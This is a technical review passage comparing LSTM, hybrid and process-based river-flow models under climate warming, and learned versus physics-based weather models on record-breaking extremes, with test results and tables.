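If demand in the example is 3 millimetres, the network returns the excess 1 millimetre to the river, raising the flow to 5. With this limit, the predicted losses closely followed those of the process-based models under both formulas. The trash cell also matched the satellite-based evaporation about as well as the best process-based models did, although the network had trained only on river flow. Part of that agreement may arise because the satellite-based estimate itself uses Priestley–Taylor demand.

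The limited network also predicted the large losses when it received Hamon demand, so its projections are only as accurate as the demand formula it uses. This is still an improvement, because scientists can examine a formula far more easily than a network's weights. The design assumes that water is lost only through evaporation, which would be wrong where people pump water away or groundwater flows out under the edge of the catchment.

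Strict conservation can also make a network less accurate. In the tests in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process*, forcing the water balance to close appeared to reduce the models' overall skill. Measurement errors may be the reason. If a gauge misses a tenth of the snowfall, an ordinary LSTM can learn to predict the missing meltwater, but a conserving one can't release water that was never recorded as input. Around the Great Lakes, the loss of accuracy was small. The ordinary LSTM had the best NSE in held-out catchments, and the limited version had the smallest bias in total flow.

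### The case for a continental LSTM

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, reached a more favourable view of LSTMs. They studied 148 catchments in north-eastern North America, with average temperatures from 0.5 to 11.1 °C. They calibrated four traditional process-based models on each catchment separately. They also trained a regional LSTM on all 148 catchments and a continental LSTM on these plus 1,000 more, most of them in warmer parts of the continent. In a five-year test period, the continental LSTM had a median NSE of 0.76, the regional LSTM just over 0.71, and the best traditional model 0.63.

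Martel and colleagues argue mainly that today's warm catchments can stand in for the future of cold ones. The continental LSTM has trained on many warm catchments, whereas a traditional model calibrated on one cold catchment has to extrapolate. They acknowledge that without future flow data they have to rely mostly on theoretical arguments, but they added two indirect tests.

One of these used precipitation elasticity, the percentage change in flow for each 1% change in precipitation. They increased all precipitation by 20% and left temperature unchanged. The continental LSTM's median flow rose by 31.1%, an elasticity of about 1.55 (31.1/20). They compared the results with published estimates calculated from observations for 20 catchments in the region.

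| Source | Median elasticity | Catchments with elasticity below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J (traditional) | 1.77 | 7% |
| HMETS (traditional) | 1.72 | 16% |
| HSAMI (traditional) | 1.65 | 23% |
| Continental LSTM | 1.55 | 37% |
| Regional LSTM | 1.51 | 48% |
| Estimates from observations | – | 75% |

The LSTMs were closest to the observations, although 20 catchments are a small sample and other methods give different estimates. The fourth traditional model, MOHYSE, a very simple model for teaching undergraduates, also gave a rise of 31.1%. It was the least accurate model in the test period, so a model can give a realistic elasticity without being accurate. The comparison also leaves out the response to temperature, which was the problem around the Great Lakes.

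The other test used places that already have the climate projected for a catchment. For each of the 148 catchments and each of 22 climate models, Martel and colleagues searched the 1,000 additional catchments for the 10 closest matches in size, temperature and precipitation. They then compared the yearly cycle of flow that each river model projected for the end of the century with the average cycle observed in the 10 matches. Across the 3,256 comparisons, the continental LSTM had the smallest errors, followed by the regional LSTM. The differences were small but statistically significant.

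The continental LSTM had an advantage in this test because it had trained on the same 1,000 catchments that supplied the matches. The regional LSTM had not, so its second place is better evidence than the continental model's result.

A more serious problem is that today's warm catchments also tend to be sunnier. A model that attributes the effect of sunlight to temperature will predict that a warming northern catchment dries out until it resembles a southern one, and it will score well on this test. In the comparison of the 531 US catchments, sunlight was associated with roughly this much extra drying. Neither of Martel and colleagues' LSTMs received sunlight as an input, so they had little chance of separating the two effects.

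The traditional models were not the strongest possible comparison either. All four used temperature-based formulas for evaporative demand, the kind that gave losses of 17–25% around the Great Lakes. When Martel and colleagues ran all six models on full climate projections, they found similar changes in average yearly flow, although the LSTMs projected much larger decreases in autumn. The similarity in yearly flow fits the Great Lakes results, where the LSTM also resembled process-based models with temperature-based demand. An energy-based formula might have given different results.

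Martel and colleagues make a good case that a continental LSTM is better than a regional LSTM or a traditional model with a temperature-based formula, but they don't show that the continental LSTM's response to warming is the right size. Accuracy on past flows can't show this, since the Great Lakes LSTM was also accurate on past flows. Matching catchments can test it only if temperature and precipitation are the only important differences between them and the future river. The energy argument avoids both problems, but it covers only total runoff and depends on how well the formula describes a warmer world.

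### A shared set of physical tests

These experiments are hard to compare because they used different models, places and criteria. HydroTuring, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, applies the same 37 tests, called probes, to many models. Of these, 24 cover the conservation of water, 7 cover energy and 6 cover the movement of water in channels. Each probe generates new weather from a random seed, so developers cannot train a model on the test cases. Many probes run a model twice with one difference between the runs, such as warmer air or an extra storm. A model passes a probe only if it meets every criterion for every seed.

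To check the probes themselves, Li and colleagues built 18 models that obey the relevant physics exactly and 59 with deliberate faults. An exact model must pass, and a faulty one must fail for the intended reason. The leaking model, which loses 15% of its water and still reaches an NSE of 0.93, is one of the faulty ones. A simple calculation shows how such a high score is possible. If a simulated flow is 15% too low every day and the observed flow has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

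NSE = 1 − 0.15² · (1 + μ²/σ²)

If the mean and standard deviation are equal, the NSE is 1 − 0.0225 × 2, or about 0.96. A steady loss barely lowers the score, because the timing of the peaks and dips is still right.

The water-balance probes detect the leak by comparing precipitation with the sum of evaporation, runoff and changes in storage. The allowed imbalance over a whole run is 5% of precipitation. Among the 22 evaluated models that reported an imbalance on the main probe, the largest was 2.5%, so none leaked on a similar scale. Most failures involved responses to changed inputs, or impossible amounts of stored or evaporated water. One process-based model evaporated 1.27 times the demand it was given, and another stored 20.3 millimetres of water on leaves that could hold only 2 millimetres.

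Li and colleagues evaluated 32 models. The three exact models passed every probe that applied to them, the 22 process-based models passed 76% of theirs, and the seven learned models passed 74%. The similar pass rates of the process-based and learned models are weak evidence that the two kinds are equally reliable, because five of the seven learned models were the same water-conserving network saved at different stages of training, and a sixth was a hybrid built around HBV. The seventh, an ordinary LSTM, passed 5 of 11 probes.

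The water-conserving network conserved water to within 0.001% at every stage, but it failed two to six other probes, with two failures at an early stage and six at a much later one. At the later stage, it predicted less runoff from a 60-millimetre storm on wet ground than on dry ground. The hybrid passed the warming and extreme-rain probes but failed six others. For instance, when precipitation fell as rain instead of snow, its predicted runoff changed by about 35% of the amount involved, although the total water was the same.

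The ordinary LSTM, the publicly released flood-forecasting model, outputs only river flow. This rules out 26 of the 37 probes, including all those that check a full water balance, so those checks could not show whether it loses water as the leaking model does. The table lists the probes it failed.

| Change in the test | Result for the LSTM | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changed by 0.088 mm per mm of change in demand | At least 0.10, in the right direction |
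| Largest storm made up to 10 times larger | 7% of the extra rain ran off | At least 10% |
| Two years without rain | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day | Flow declines |
| Rain in place of snow | Runoff fell by 8.4% of the rain | Within 5% |
| Extra storm of 120 mm | Flow later fell 0.18 mm a day below the run without the storm | No decrease |
| Hourly instead of daily weather data | Runoff differed by 73.8% of precipitation | Within 10% |

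The last failure occurred because the network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treated each hour as a day. This has little to do with climate. The dry-weather result is more worrying for projections. A catchment without rain can only drain what it has stored, but the LSTM predicted a steady flow for two years, apparently because the rivers it was trained on rarely stop flowing.

The LSTM passed the probes that its design or common conditions in its training data made easy. Its predicted flow did not respond to a storm before the storm arrived, became steady under constant weather, and was higher when the catchment started wet.

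Li and colleagues warn that their results apply to a model together with the software that connects it to the tests. An early run of the hybrid used a different setting for one catchment characteristic, which changed two of its results. The LSTM may also have failed some tests because the catchment was invented and the inputs were approximated.

### Too weak in one test, too strong in another

Around the Great Lakes, the LSTM lost too much water under warming, whereas the flood-forecasting LSTM in HydroTuring lost too little. Its runoff moved in the right direction for all five seeds, but for three of them the change was below the minimum. For the seed shown in the table, the LSTM gave a change of 0.088 millimetres per millimetre of demand, compared with 0.20 for an exact model.

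The contrast comes partly from the criteria. Suppose a catchment has 400 millimetres of runoff a year and warming adds 80 millimetres of demand. A 20% loss of runoff, as in the Great Lakes LSTM, is 80 millimetres, or 1.0 millimetre per millimetre of added demand. An 8% loss, as in the process-based models with Priestley–Taylor demand, is 32 millimetres, or 0.4 millimetres per millimetre. The HydroTuring criterion, as Li and colleagues describe it, sets a minimum of 0.10 and no maximum. The Great Lakes LSTM could therefore pass the warming probe with a response that Wi and Steinschneider consider unrealistically large.

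The two networks also seem to respond differently. One reason may be that the flood-forecasting LSTM had learned part of the effect of climate from each catchment's fixed attributes, which the warming probe left unchanged.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wi and Steinschneider also left the fixed facts unchanged in their main test, and their LSTM still lost too much water. When they updated the facts, the Great Lakes networks became less realistic, and 15–40% of catchments gained water, depending on the network and the demand formula. The LSTM trained on 531 catchments gave stable predictions with or without the update.

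The more basic cause is probably that training can divide the combined effect of correlated inputs among temperature, sunlight and the fixed facts in different ways. A warming test shows only the share assigned to the inputs it changes. The model's response is too strong if temperature's share is too large, and too weak if it is too small.

The results of Martel and colleagues support this explanation. Their two LSTMs had the same design and inputs and differed only in their training catchments. When the team raised temperatures by 3 or 6 °C without changing precipitation, average flow changed more in the regional LSTM than in any of the four traditional models, and less in the continental LSTM.

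## River-flow models tested on later, warmer decades and on larger floods

River gauges have recorded how flow changed as the climate warmed. Hydrologists can therefore fit a model to data from cooler years and compare its predictions for warmer years with the measured flow.

### The differential split-sample test

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of increasingly difficult tests to let hydrologists try a model in conditions close to those of its intended use. In an ordinary split-sample test, they fit the model to one part of a record and score it on another. In a differential split-sample test, the two parts have contrasting climates, such as a wet decade and a dry one. Proxy-basin tests are harder because hydrologists also apply the model to a catchment whose flow data they did not use to fit it.

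*Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian, 2009) reported all four tests for 600 French catchments, using GR4J, a process-based model with four parameters. The scores are NSE values for the square root of flow, which gives floods less weight than usual.

| Test | Catchment | Climate | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Same | Similar | 0.80 |
| Differential split-sample | Same | Contrasting | 0.79 |
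| Proxy-basin | Different | Similar | 0.55 |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Different | Contrasting | 0.54 |

Testing in a contrasting climate lowered the median score by only 0.01, while testing in another catchment lowered it by 0.25. But such a test can use only the contrasts in the record. Klemeš himself regarded a pass as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

Researchers were late to test LSTMs this way. In *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) suggested them for climate studies because a network trained on hundreds of rivers has data from many climates. They calculated which catchment characteristics most affected the network's output, but did not test its accuracy on a climate unlike those in its training data.

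### Central Europe after 1.4 °C of warming

Bohl and colleagues tested the models in new places as well as a new climate, as in the hardest of Klemeš's tests. They divided their 918 catchments into five groups, trained the LSTM and the hybrid on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups so that each was held out once. For HBV, they borrowed parameters from the 10 most similar catchments and averaged the 10 simulated flows. They also ran HBV with parameters calibrated in the catchment itself, as most climate impact studies do.

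The team scored the models on the training period, on 2000–2023, and on each catchment's five warmest years since 2000. In those five years, the median catchment was 2.0 °C warmer than in the training period.

| Model | Median NSE, 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years | Median change, 2000–2023 | Median change, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
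| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| HBV, local parameters | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The last two columns give the median of the changes in individual catchments, which can differ from the change in the median.

The LSTM was the most accurate model in 1960–1990 and lost the most accuracy afterwards, but it was still the most accurate in the warmer years. Its loss was small compared with the effect of borrowing HBV's parameters instead of calibrating them locally, which lowered HBV's accuracy by 0.10, about three times as much. The loss looks larger as a share of the LSTM's error, since its squared error relative to the variance of the flow rose by about a fifth, from 0.21 to 0.25.

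An NSE can also fall because the river's flow varied less, and high flows did decline between the two periods. This effect would lower the least accurate model's score most. If the variance fell by 5% and the errors stayed the same, the LSTM's NSE would drop by about 0.01 and that of HBV with borrowed parameters by about 0.02. The LSTM's NSE fell more than HBV's, so lower variance does not explain the LSTM's larger loss.

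Bohl and colleagues also used the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which gives more weight to the total amount of water:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations, and β is the ratio of their means. A perfect simulation has a KGE of 1. The LSTM's median KGE fell from 0.76 to 0.71 in 2000–2023 and 0.69 in the warmest years, while the hybrid's fell from 0.72 to 0.70 and 0.69. The LSTM's lead in KGE therefore disappeared in the warmest years. Most of the drop in its score came from errors in the mean and variability of the flow. Its median β fell from 0.99 to 0.94, meaning it simulated about 6% too little water.

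The same problem appears in the simulated changes from 1960–1990.

| | Change in mean flow, 2000–2023 | Change in mean flow, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −5.0% | −7.4% |

High flows, the level a river exceeds on about 1% of days, fell by 3.6% and 9.7% in the observations. The LSTM simulated declines of 7.0% and 13.4%, while the hybrid and HBV stayed close to the observations. These results from real rivers support the finding from artificial warming around the Great Lakes that an LSTM can simulate too much drying. For mean flow, the hybrid agreed well with the observed decline in the warmest years, but over 2000–2023 as a whole it exaggerated the decline almost as much as the LSTM did. Bohl and colleagues nevertheless describe both the hybrid and HBV as agreeing well with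 the observed changes.

The locally calibrated HBV complicates the claim that process equations transfer better to a warmer climate. Its median KGE fell from 0.75 to 0.69, and its median loss per catchment was 0.05, the same as the LSTM's. Some of this loss may be unrelated to warming, because the team calibrated HBV on the same 1960–1990 flows that produced its earlier score, and it would probably have done worse in any other period. HBV with borrowed parameters lost little, but it was the least accurate model from the start.

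The hybrid had an advantage over HBV alone because its LSTM recalculated HBV's parameters from the weather of 2000–2023. This requires no flow data, so a planner could do the same with a climate projection. The standalone LSTM had trained only on Central European catchments. Bohl and colleagues suggest that adding warmer regions might reduce its loss of accuracy, but they did not test this.

### What a planner needs from the model

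A reservoir planner who will use the simulated flows directly needs the model with the smallest error in the warmer climate, regardless of how much better that model performed in 1975. The LSTM is the best choice by NSE and ties with the hybrid by KGE. Its median NSE in 2000–2023 was 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the locally calibrated HBV, even though the LSTM had never trained on the test catchments.

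The ranking can change if the planner applies only the simulated percentage change to the measured flow, because a constant percentage error then cancels out. Suppose a river carries 100 million cubic metres a year in the old climate and 95.4 million in the new one. A model that always simulates 10% too little flow gives 90 million and then 85.9 million, the correct decline of 4.6%. A model that gives 100 million and then 91.5 million has a smaller error in both periods, but its decline of 8.5% is nearly twice the real one. For this purpose, HBV with borrowed parameters gave the best regional figure for 2000–2023, despite having the lowest NSE.

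The LSTM's lead over the hybrid in median NSE shrank from 0.08 to 0.04 after 1.4 °C of warming, but it was 0.06 in the five warmest years, which were 2.0 °C warmer than the training period. Extending the first drop in a straight line, which would put the lead at zero at 2.8 °C, is therefore unreliable. The KGE lead fell from 0.04 to 0.01 to zero. The hybrid caught up on KGE but not on NSE, and these results do not show which model will be better in 2060.

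### Snow

Bohl and colleagues repeated the comparison in catchments where more than 30% of the precipitation fell on days below freezing, excluding those with large glaciers. All three models lost similar amounts of accuracy there in the warmer periods, and the LSTM remained the most accurate throughout. The hybrid and HBV lost less accuracy than the LSTM only in catchments where rain dominates.

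Both the hybrid and HBV calculate snow explicitly, so the team could compare their snowpacks with gridded estimates for 61 Swiss and Austrian catchments. In the training period, the hybrid's snowpack contained 24% too little water and HBV's 22%. In the warmest years, the shortfalls grew to 33% for the hybrid and 37% for HBV. Too little snow in winter leaves too little meltwater in spring and summer. In 2000–2023, the hybrid underestimated the mean flow of snowy catchments by 14%, HBV by 24% and the LSTM by 7%.

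Part of the shortfall may arise because precipitation gauges miss some of the falling snow. The hybrid and HBV, like the mass-conserving LSTM, can't make up for water missing from their input. Hydrologists often add a snowfall correction factor to HBV, but Bohl and colleagues left it out because it is hard to transfer between catchments. However, a gauge that misses a fixed share of the snow should cause a fairly steady percentage error, so the growing shortfall probably also reflects the simple melt formula. A process equation can therefore transfer badly to a warmer climate if it leaves out part of the process.

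### Dry decades in Australia

All three models also simulated too much flow during droughts. For HBV with borrowed parameters, the median excess grew from 8.8% in 1960–1990 to 15.5% in the warmest years. Hydrologists had found larger errors of this kind in south-eastern Australia, where rainfall varies much more from decade to decade.

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, tested three process-based models on 216 catchments there. Instead of choosing two contrasting periods in advance, they calibrated each model on every 10-year window of the record and scored it on every other window that did not overlap. This gave up to 156 tests per catchment. They avoided comparing NSE values between periods and instead calculated

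loss = (error with parameters from another period / error with parameters from the same period) − 1

If a model has an error of 10 when calibrated on the test period itself and 12 when calibrated on another period, the loss is 20%. Both errors are measured on the same flows, so a change in the river's variability does not distort the comparison.

Moving the parameters between periods with similar rainfall already lowered performance by about 18–20%. When the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, the typical loss rose to about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. Moving the parameters from a dry period to a wet one lowered performance less. Losses showed no similar trend with temperature differences, but water limits evaporation more than energy does in this region, so that result may not hold for the Alps.

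When rainfall differed by 10–20% and evaporative demand by 1–2% between the calibration and test periods, the models' errors in total runoff averaged about 20%, enough to matter for water supply. The models overestimated runoff when the calibration period was wetter than the test period and underestimated it when it was drier. The errors varied greatly between rivers. For the Rose River, the simulated flows of 1978–1987 were much the same whichever period was used for calibration, but for Pranjip Creek they ranged from far too low to far too high, almost exactly in order of the rainfall in the calibration period. Coron and colleagues could not find a catchment characteristic that predicted which rivers would be sensitive to the choice of calibration period, although the worst cases tended to be rivers that receive only a small share of the rain.

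In *Climate non-stationarity*, Vaze, Post and colleagues (2010) had earlier tested four models on 61 catchments in the same region. They judged that a model calibrated on more than 20 years of data was generally usable if future rainfall was at most 15% lower or 20% higher than in those years. They also found that the models performed worse when conditions went from wet to dry than from dry to wet. For a region expected to become drier, they recommended calibrating on the recent drought years.

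That drought, the Millennium Drought, lasted from about 1997 to 2010 and affected more than 500,000 square kilometres. In many places it was the longest on record. Fowler and colleagues cite an estimate that river flows this low should occur less than once in 300 years. The drought also triggered the concept shift in the relation between rain and runoff, especially in drier, flatter catchments with little forest.

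An ordinary differential split-sample test could have missed this shift. The affected catchments had been through dry years before 1997, and the old relation had held in those years. A modeller in 1996 could have calibrated a model on wet years, tested it successfully on the earlier dry years, and still overestimated the flow in the following decade. Rainfall was similarly low in those earlier years, but not for as long.

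The old relation also did not return everywhere after the drought ended. Monash University's *Victoria's water catchments may not recover from drought* describes a study, led by Tim Peterson, of 161 catchments. Nearly eight years after the drought, a third of them had not recovered, and about 80% of those showed no sign of recovering soon. Fowler and colleagues report that Peterson's team thought the missing water had most likely evaporated, partly through plants, rather than soaked into the ground.

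Similar shifts have occurred elsewhere. Campion and colleagues cite a 32% drop in the share of rain that became runoff on China's Loess Plateau in the 1990s. They also cite droughts in which flow was lower than the earlier relation predicted, by as much as 51% in California and 85% in Europe.

A learned model can do better than a process-based one on later decades. Clark, Lerat and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for monthly rainfall–runoff modelling*, trained a small LSTM for each of 496 Australian catchments on monthly data up to 1995 and tested it on 1996–2020. The LSTM matched or beat WAPABA, a process-based model, in 69% of the catchments and handled the new conditions better. In Central Europe, by contrast, the LSTM lost more accuracy than HBV with borrowed parameters.

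The Australian result does not show that the LSTM had learned how a long drought changes a catchment, because it received only six months of weather at a time, too little to distinguish the second year of a drought from the tenth. The catchments also spanned the continent, including areas outside the drought. A better explanation may be that WAPABA was a weaker benchmark in dry conditions. Clark, Lerat and colleagues did not test a hybrid model, and their monthly time step makes their results hard to compare with those from Europe.

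### Floods larger than those in training

Studies of extreme floods also rank LSTMs differently, but the rankings are compatible because the studies compared LSTMs with different kinds of models. According to Bohl and colleagues, Frame and colleagues found in 2022 that LSTMs tended to beat process-based models on floods larger than any in the training data. In 2025, the teams of Acuña Espinoza and Baste found that LSTMs underestimated the most severe floods compared with hybrid models.

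Newer results fit less well with the finding in favour of LSTMs. Yang and colleagues compared an hourly hybrid model with several LSTMs and with the National Water Model, the US government's process-based system. The table shows median results for a standard set of smaller US catchments in 2009–2018.

| Model | Type | NSE | High-flow error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-LSTM | LSTM | 0.726 | 16.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% |
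| National Water Model | Process-based | 0.545 | 17.1% |
| LSTM-TRoute | LSTM with river routing | 0.457 | 37.9% |

In a larger comparison at 2,831 gauges, Yang and colleagues counted a flood as captured if the simulated peak was within 20% of the observed one and no more than three hours early or late. Among floods expected at most once in 50 years, the hybrid captured 33% more than the process-based National Water Model and 159% more than LSTM-TRoute. The process-based model therefore beat an LSTM, contrary to the 2022 finding. But LSTM-TRoute was also far less accurate than MTS-LSTM, so the result of such a comparison depends heavily on which LSTM the researchers choose.

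How well an LSTM predicts unprecedented floods also depends on what counts as unprecedented. Yang and colleagues sorted floods by how rarely they occur at a gauge, not by whether they exceeded the largest flood in training. In the smaller catchments, their training data covered 13 years. The chance that a particular gauge had a 100-year flood in that time is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, so most such floods in the test period were probably new to their gauge. They were not necessarily new to the LSTM, because 13 years of data from 500 gauges would contain about 65 floods of that rarity (500 × 13/100). An LSTM trained on all 500 gauges can learn from those floods, while a model calibrated at a single gauge usually can't. This favours the LSTM for floods that are rare locally, but the ceiling on its output begins to matter for the largest floods anywhere in the data.

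For floods rarer than once in 100 years, MTS-LSTM had a median peak error of 59%, and the hybrid's error was about a third lower. Part of this gap may come from the models' different rainfall datasets. If a dataset misses the most intense hour of a storm, any model that relies on it will tend to underestimate the flood peak.

The hybrid's success with floods also depended on including the right process in its equations. Yang and colleagues had added a formula for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it and runs off over the surface. Without this formula and a related change that lets water drain faster, the hybrid's NSE was almost the same, at 0.706, but its peak errors were larger for every class of flood. The differences were largest for sharp floods in small, dry catchments.

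Bohl and colleagues also found that the models' ranking can change as the climate warms. On the 1% of days with the highest flow, every model predicted too little water. The LSTM's typical shortfall was 8.2% in 1960–1990, 13.7% in 2000–2023 and 13.8% in the five warmest years. The hybrid's was 11.8%, 13.3% and 10.7%, which was larger than the LSTM's in the first period but smaller in the other two. Such flows occur several times a year on average, so these results are evidence about ordinary high water, not record floods.

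### The limited range of past warming

Even the five warmest years in Central Europe were only 2.0 °C warmer than the training period, half the warming that Wi and Steinschneider applied around the Great Lakes. High-emissions projections go well beyond 2 °C by the end of the century. Separate hot years also give forests, soils and groundwater little time to adjust, so they are an imperfect substitute for a lasting climate of the same temperature.

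The periods also differ in ways other than climate. Over sixty years, land use changes, and agencies replace instruments and move gauges. Coron and colleagues note that such changes can make a model less accurate even if its response to the weather is right. Comparing several models on the same rivers reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the same data error may affect an LSTM and a process-based model differently.

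Small warming can also stop short of a threshold, such as the freezing point. A catchment with an average winter temperature of −3 °C is still below freezing after 1.4 °C of warming, so much of its winter precipitation still falls as snow. After 4 °C of warming, the average is above freezing and most of that snow may become rain. A model that handles the smaller change well could still fail at the larger one, and the European record contains no warming that large for that catchment.

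## Real forecasts of record-breaking weather

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, and every year some places have weather more extreme than anything in their own record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that land areas now set hot records several times as often as they would in a stable climate. Learned weather models step forward in time as ACE does, but they start from the observed state of the atmosphere and run for only 10 to 15 days. On average, the best of them are now more accurate than the leading physics-based models. Two studies from 2025 and early 2026 found that this lead disappears in the most extreme weather, but four studies published between June and October 2026 dispute or qualify it.

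### A model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, one of the first learned weather models, on ERA5 data for 1979–2015 with strong storms removed, then used it to forecast such storms. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers dropped every time step in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. This removed a quarter of the data.

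For comparison, they trained the same design on all the data, and on a set with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept. They trained five networks on each training set. The test covered 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

Both comparison versions forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted that a young storm would deepen for about a day, until its pressure approached 988 hectopascals, and then almost stop deepening. Its forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals. If a storm was already past the threshold at the start, the model predicted that it would weaken.

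This failure was easy to miss because the output looked like an ordinary moderate hurricane. Standard scores didn't reveal it either, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather and for weak storms, and the version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version did.

The missing storms caused the failure, since the version trained without a random quarter of the data did well. Sun and colleagues also checked the balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. The full version violated this balance near the storm's centre about as badly as the version trained without strong storms, so the violation doesn't explain the difference between them.

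### Learning from similar events elsewhere

Two more training sets each left out strong storms from one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The resulting models predicted that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. These models were usually less accurate than the model trained on the full data, but the one trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well on 3 of 13 storms there, because it had learned about strong storms from another ocean.

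The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with similar pressures, below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour.

The 2024 Dubai rainfall is a real example of this kind of transfer. It was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports this result from a second study by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who call the mechanism translocation, meaning that a global model can use what it has learned from similar events in other regions.

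Modellers often scale each variable by its global average and spread, which may help models forecast local records. Suppose the air over a desert holds 15 millimetres of water on average, with a standard deviation of 5, while the global average is 25 with a standard deviation of 15. A day with 45 millimetres is 6 standard deviations above the local average but only 1.3 above the global one. As with river models that learn from warmer catchments, this works only if the weather behaves in much the same way in the desert as in the wetter places the model learned from.

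### The case that learned models fail on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on a much larger set of events. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a value as a record if it went beyond the ERA5 extreme for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each grid cell and time counted separately.

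Across all weather, the learned models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most forecast lengths. On record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, and the gap was largest in the first few days. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data, which would resemble the ceiling on an LSTM's flow. They found the same pattern for 2018.

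### Why an average forecast looks too low on record days

A forecast without a cap can also have errors that grow with the margin. Developers typically train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error. The forecast that does this is the conditional mean, which is the average of all the outcomes that remain possible.

Suppose the local record is 40 °C. In 100 cases with the same weather pattern, the temperature peaks at 37 °C in 25, 39 °C in 50 and 41 °C in 25, and nobody can tell these cases apart in advance. The table compares three forecasts by root mean square error.

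| Forecast | Records forecast in 100 cases | Error, all cases | Error, record cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 39 °C, the mean | 0 | 1.41 °C | 2.00 °C |
| One possible outcome, drawn at random | 25 on average | 2.00 °C | 2.45 °C |
| Always 41 °C | 100 | 2.45 °C | 0 °C |

The mean forecast is the most accurate overall, but it never predicts a record and is 2 °C too low whenever one occurs. The forecast of 41 °C produces 75 false alarms, yet it gets a perfect score if the evaluation includes only the records that occurred. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

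The shortfall also grows with the size of the record. If 35 °C and 43 °C were both possible, with equal and very small probabilities, the mean would still be 39 °C, and the forecast would be 4 °C too low on a day that reached 43 °C. In general, if μ is the mean of the possible outcomes Y, and u is a threshold with some outcomes on either side,

E[μ − Y | Y > u] < 0

Van Velthoven and colleagues show that raising u never narrows this gap. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of a cap.

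Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing such an average with HRES, a single physical simulation, is unfair. The averaging explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors, because in the example a randomly drawn outcome has a larger error than the mean even in the record cases.

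HRES must have had some other advantage. ECMWF's ensemble is a set of 50 simulations from slightly different starting states. For heat records in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. A simulation picked at random from the ensemble would be warmer about half the time. HRES may have contained more information about these events, predicted temperatures that were too high, or resembled the data used to score it.

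Zhang and colleagues were aware of the forecaster's dilemma, so they also compared GraphCast with HRES only where both models forecast a record, and ran tests that counted false alarms. HRES still did better, so the dilemma alone doesn't overturn their result.

### How the reference data change the ranking

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5, the data those models were trained on. They scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. This is common practice, but the two references often disagree about records. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test on a coarser grid. For 2020, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records and the operational analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 records appeared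 in both.

The next table gives their errors for two-day forecasts of the records found in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against the operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
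| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

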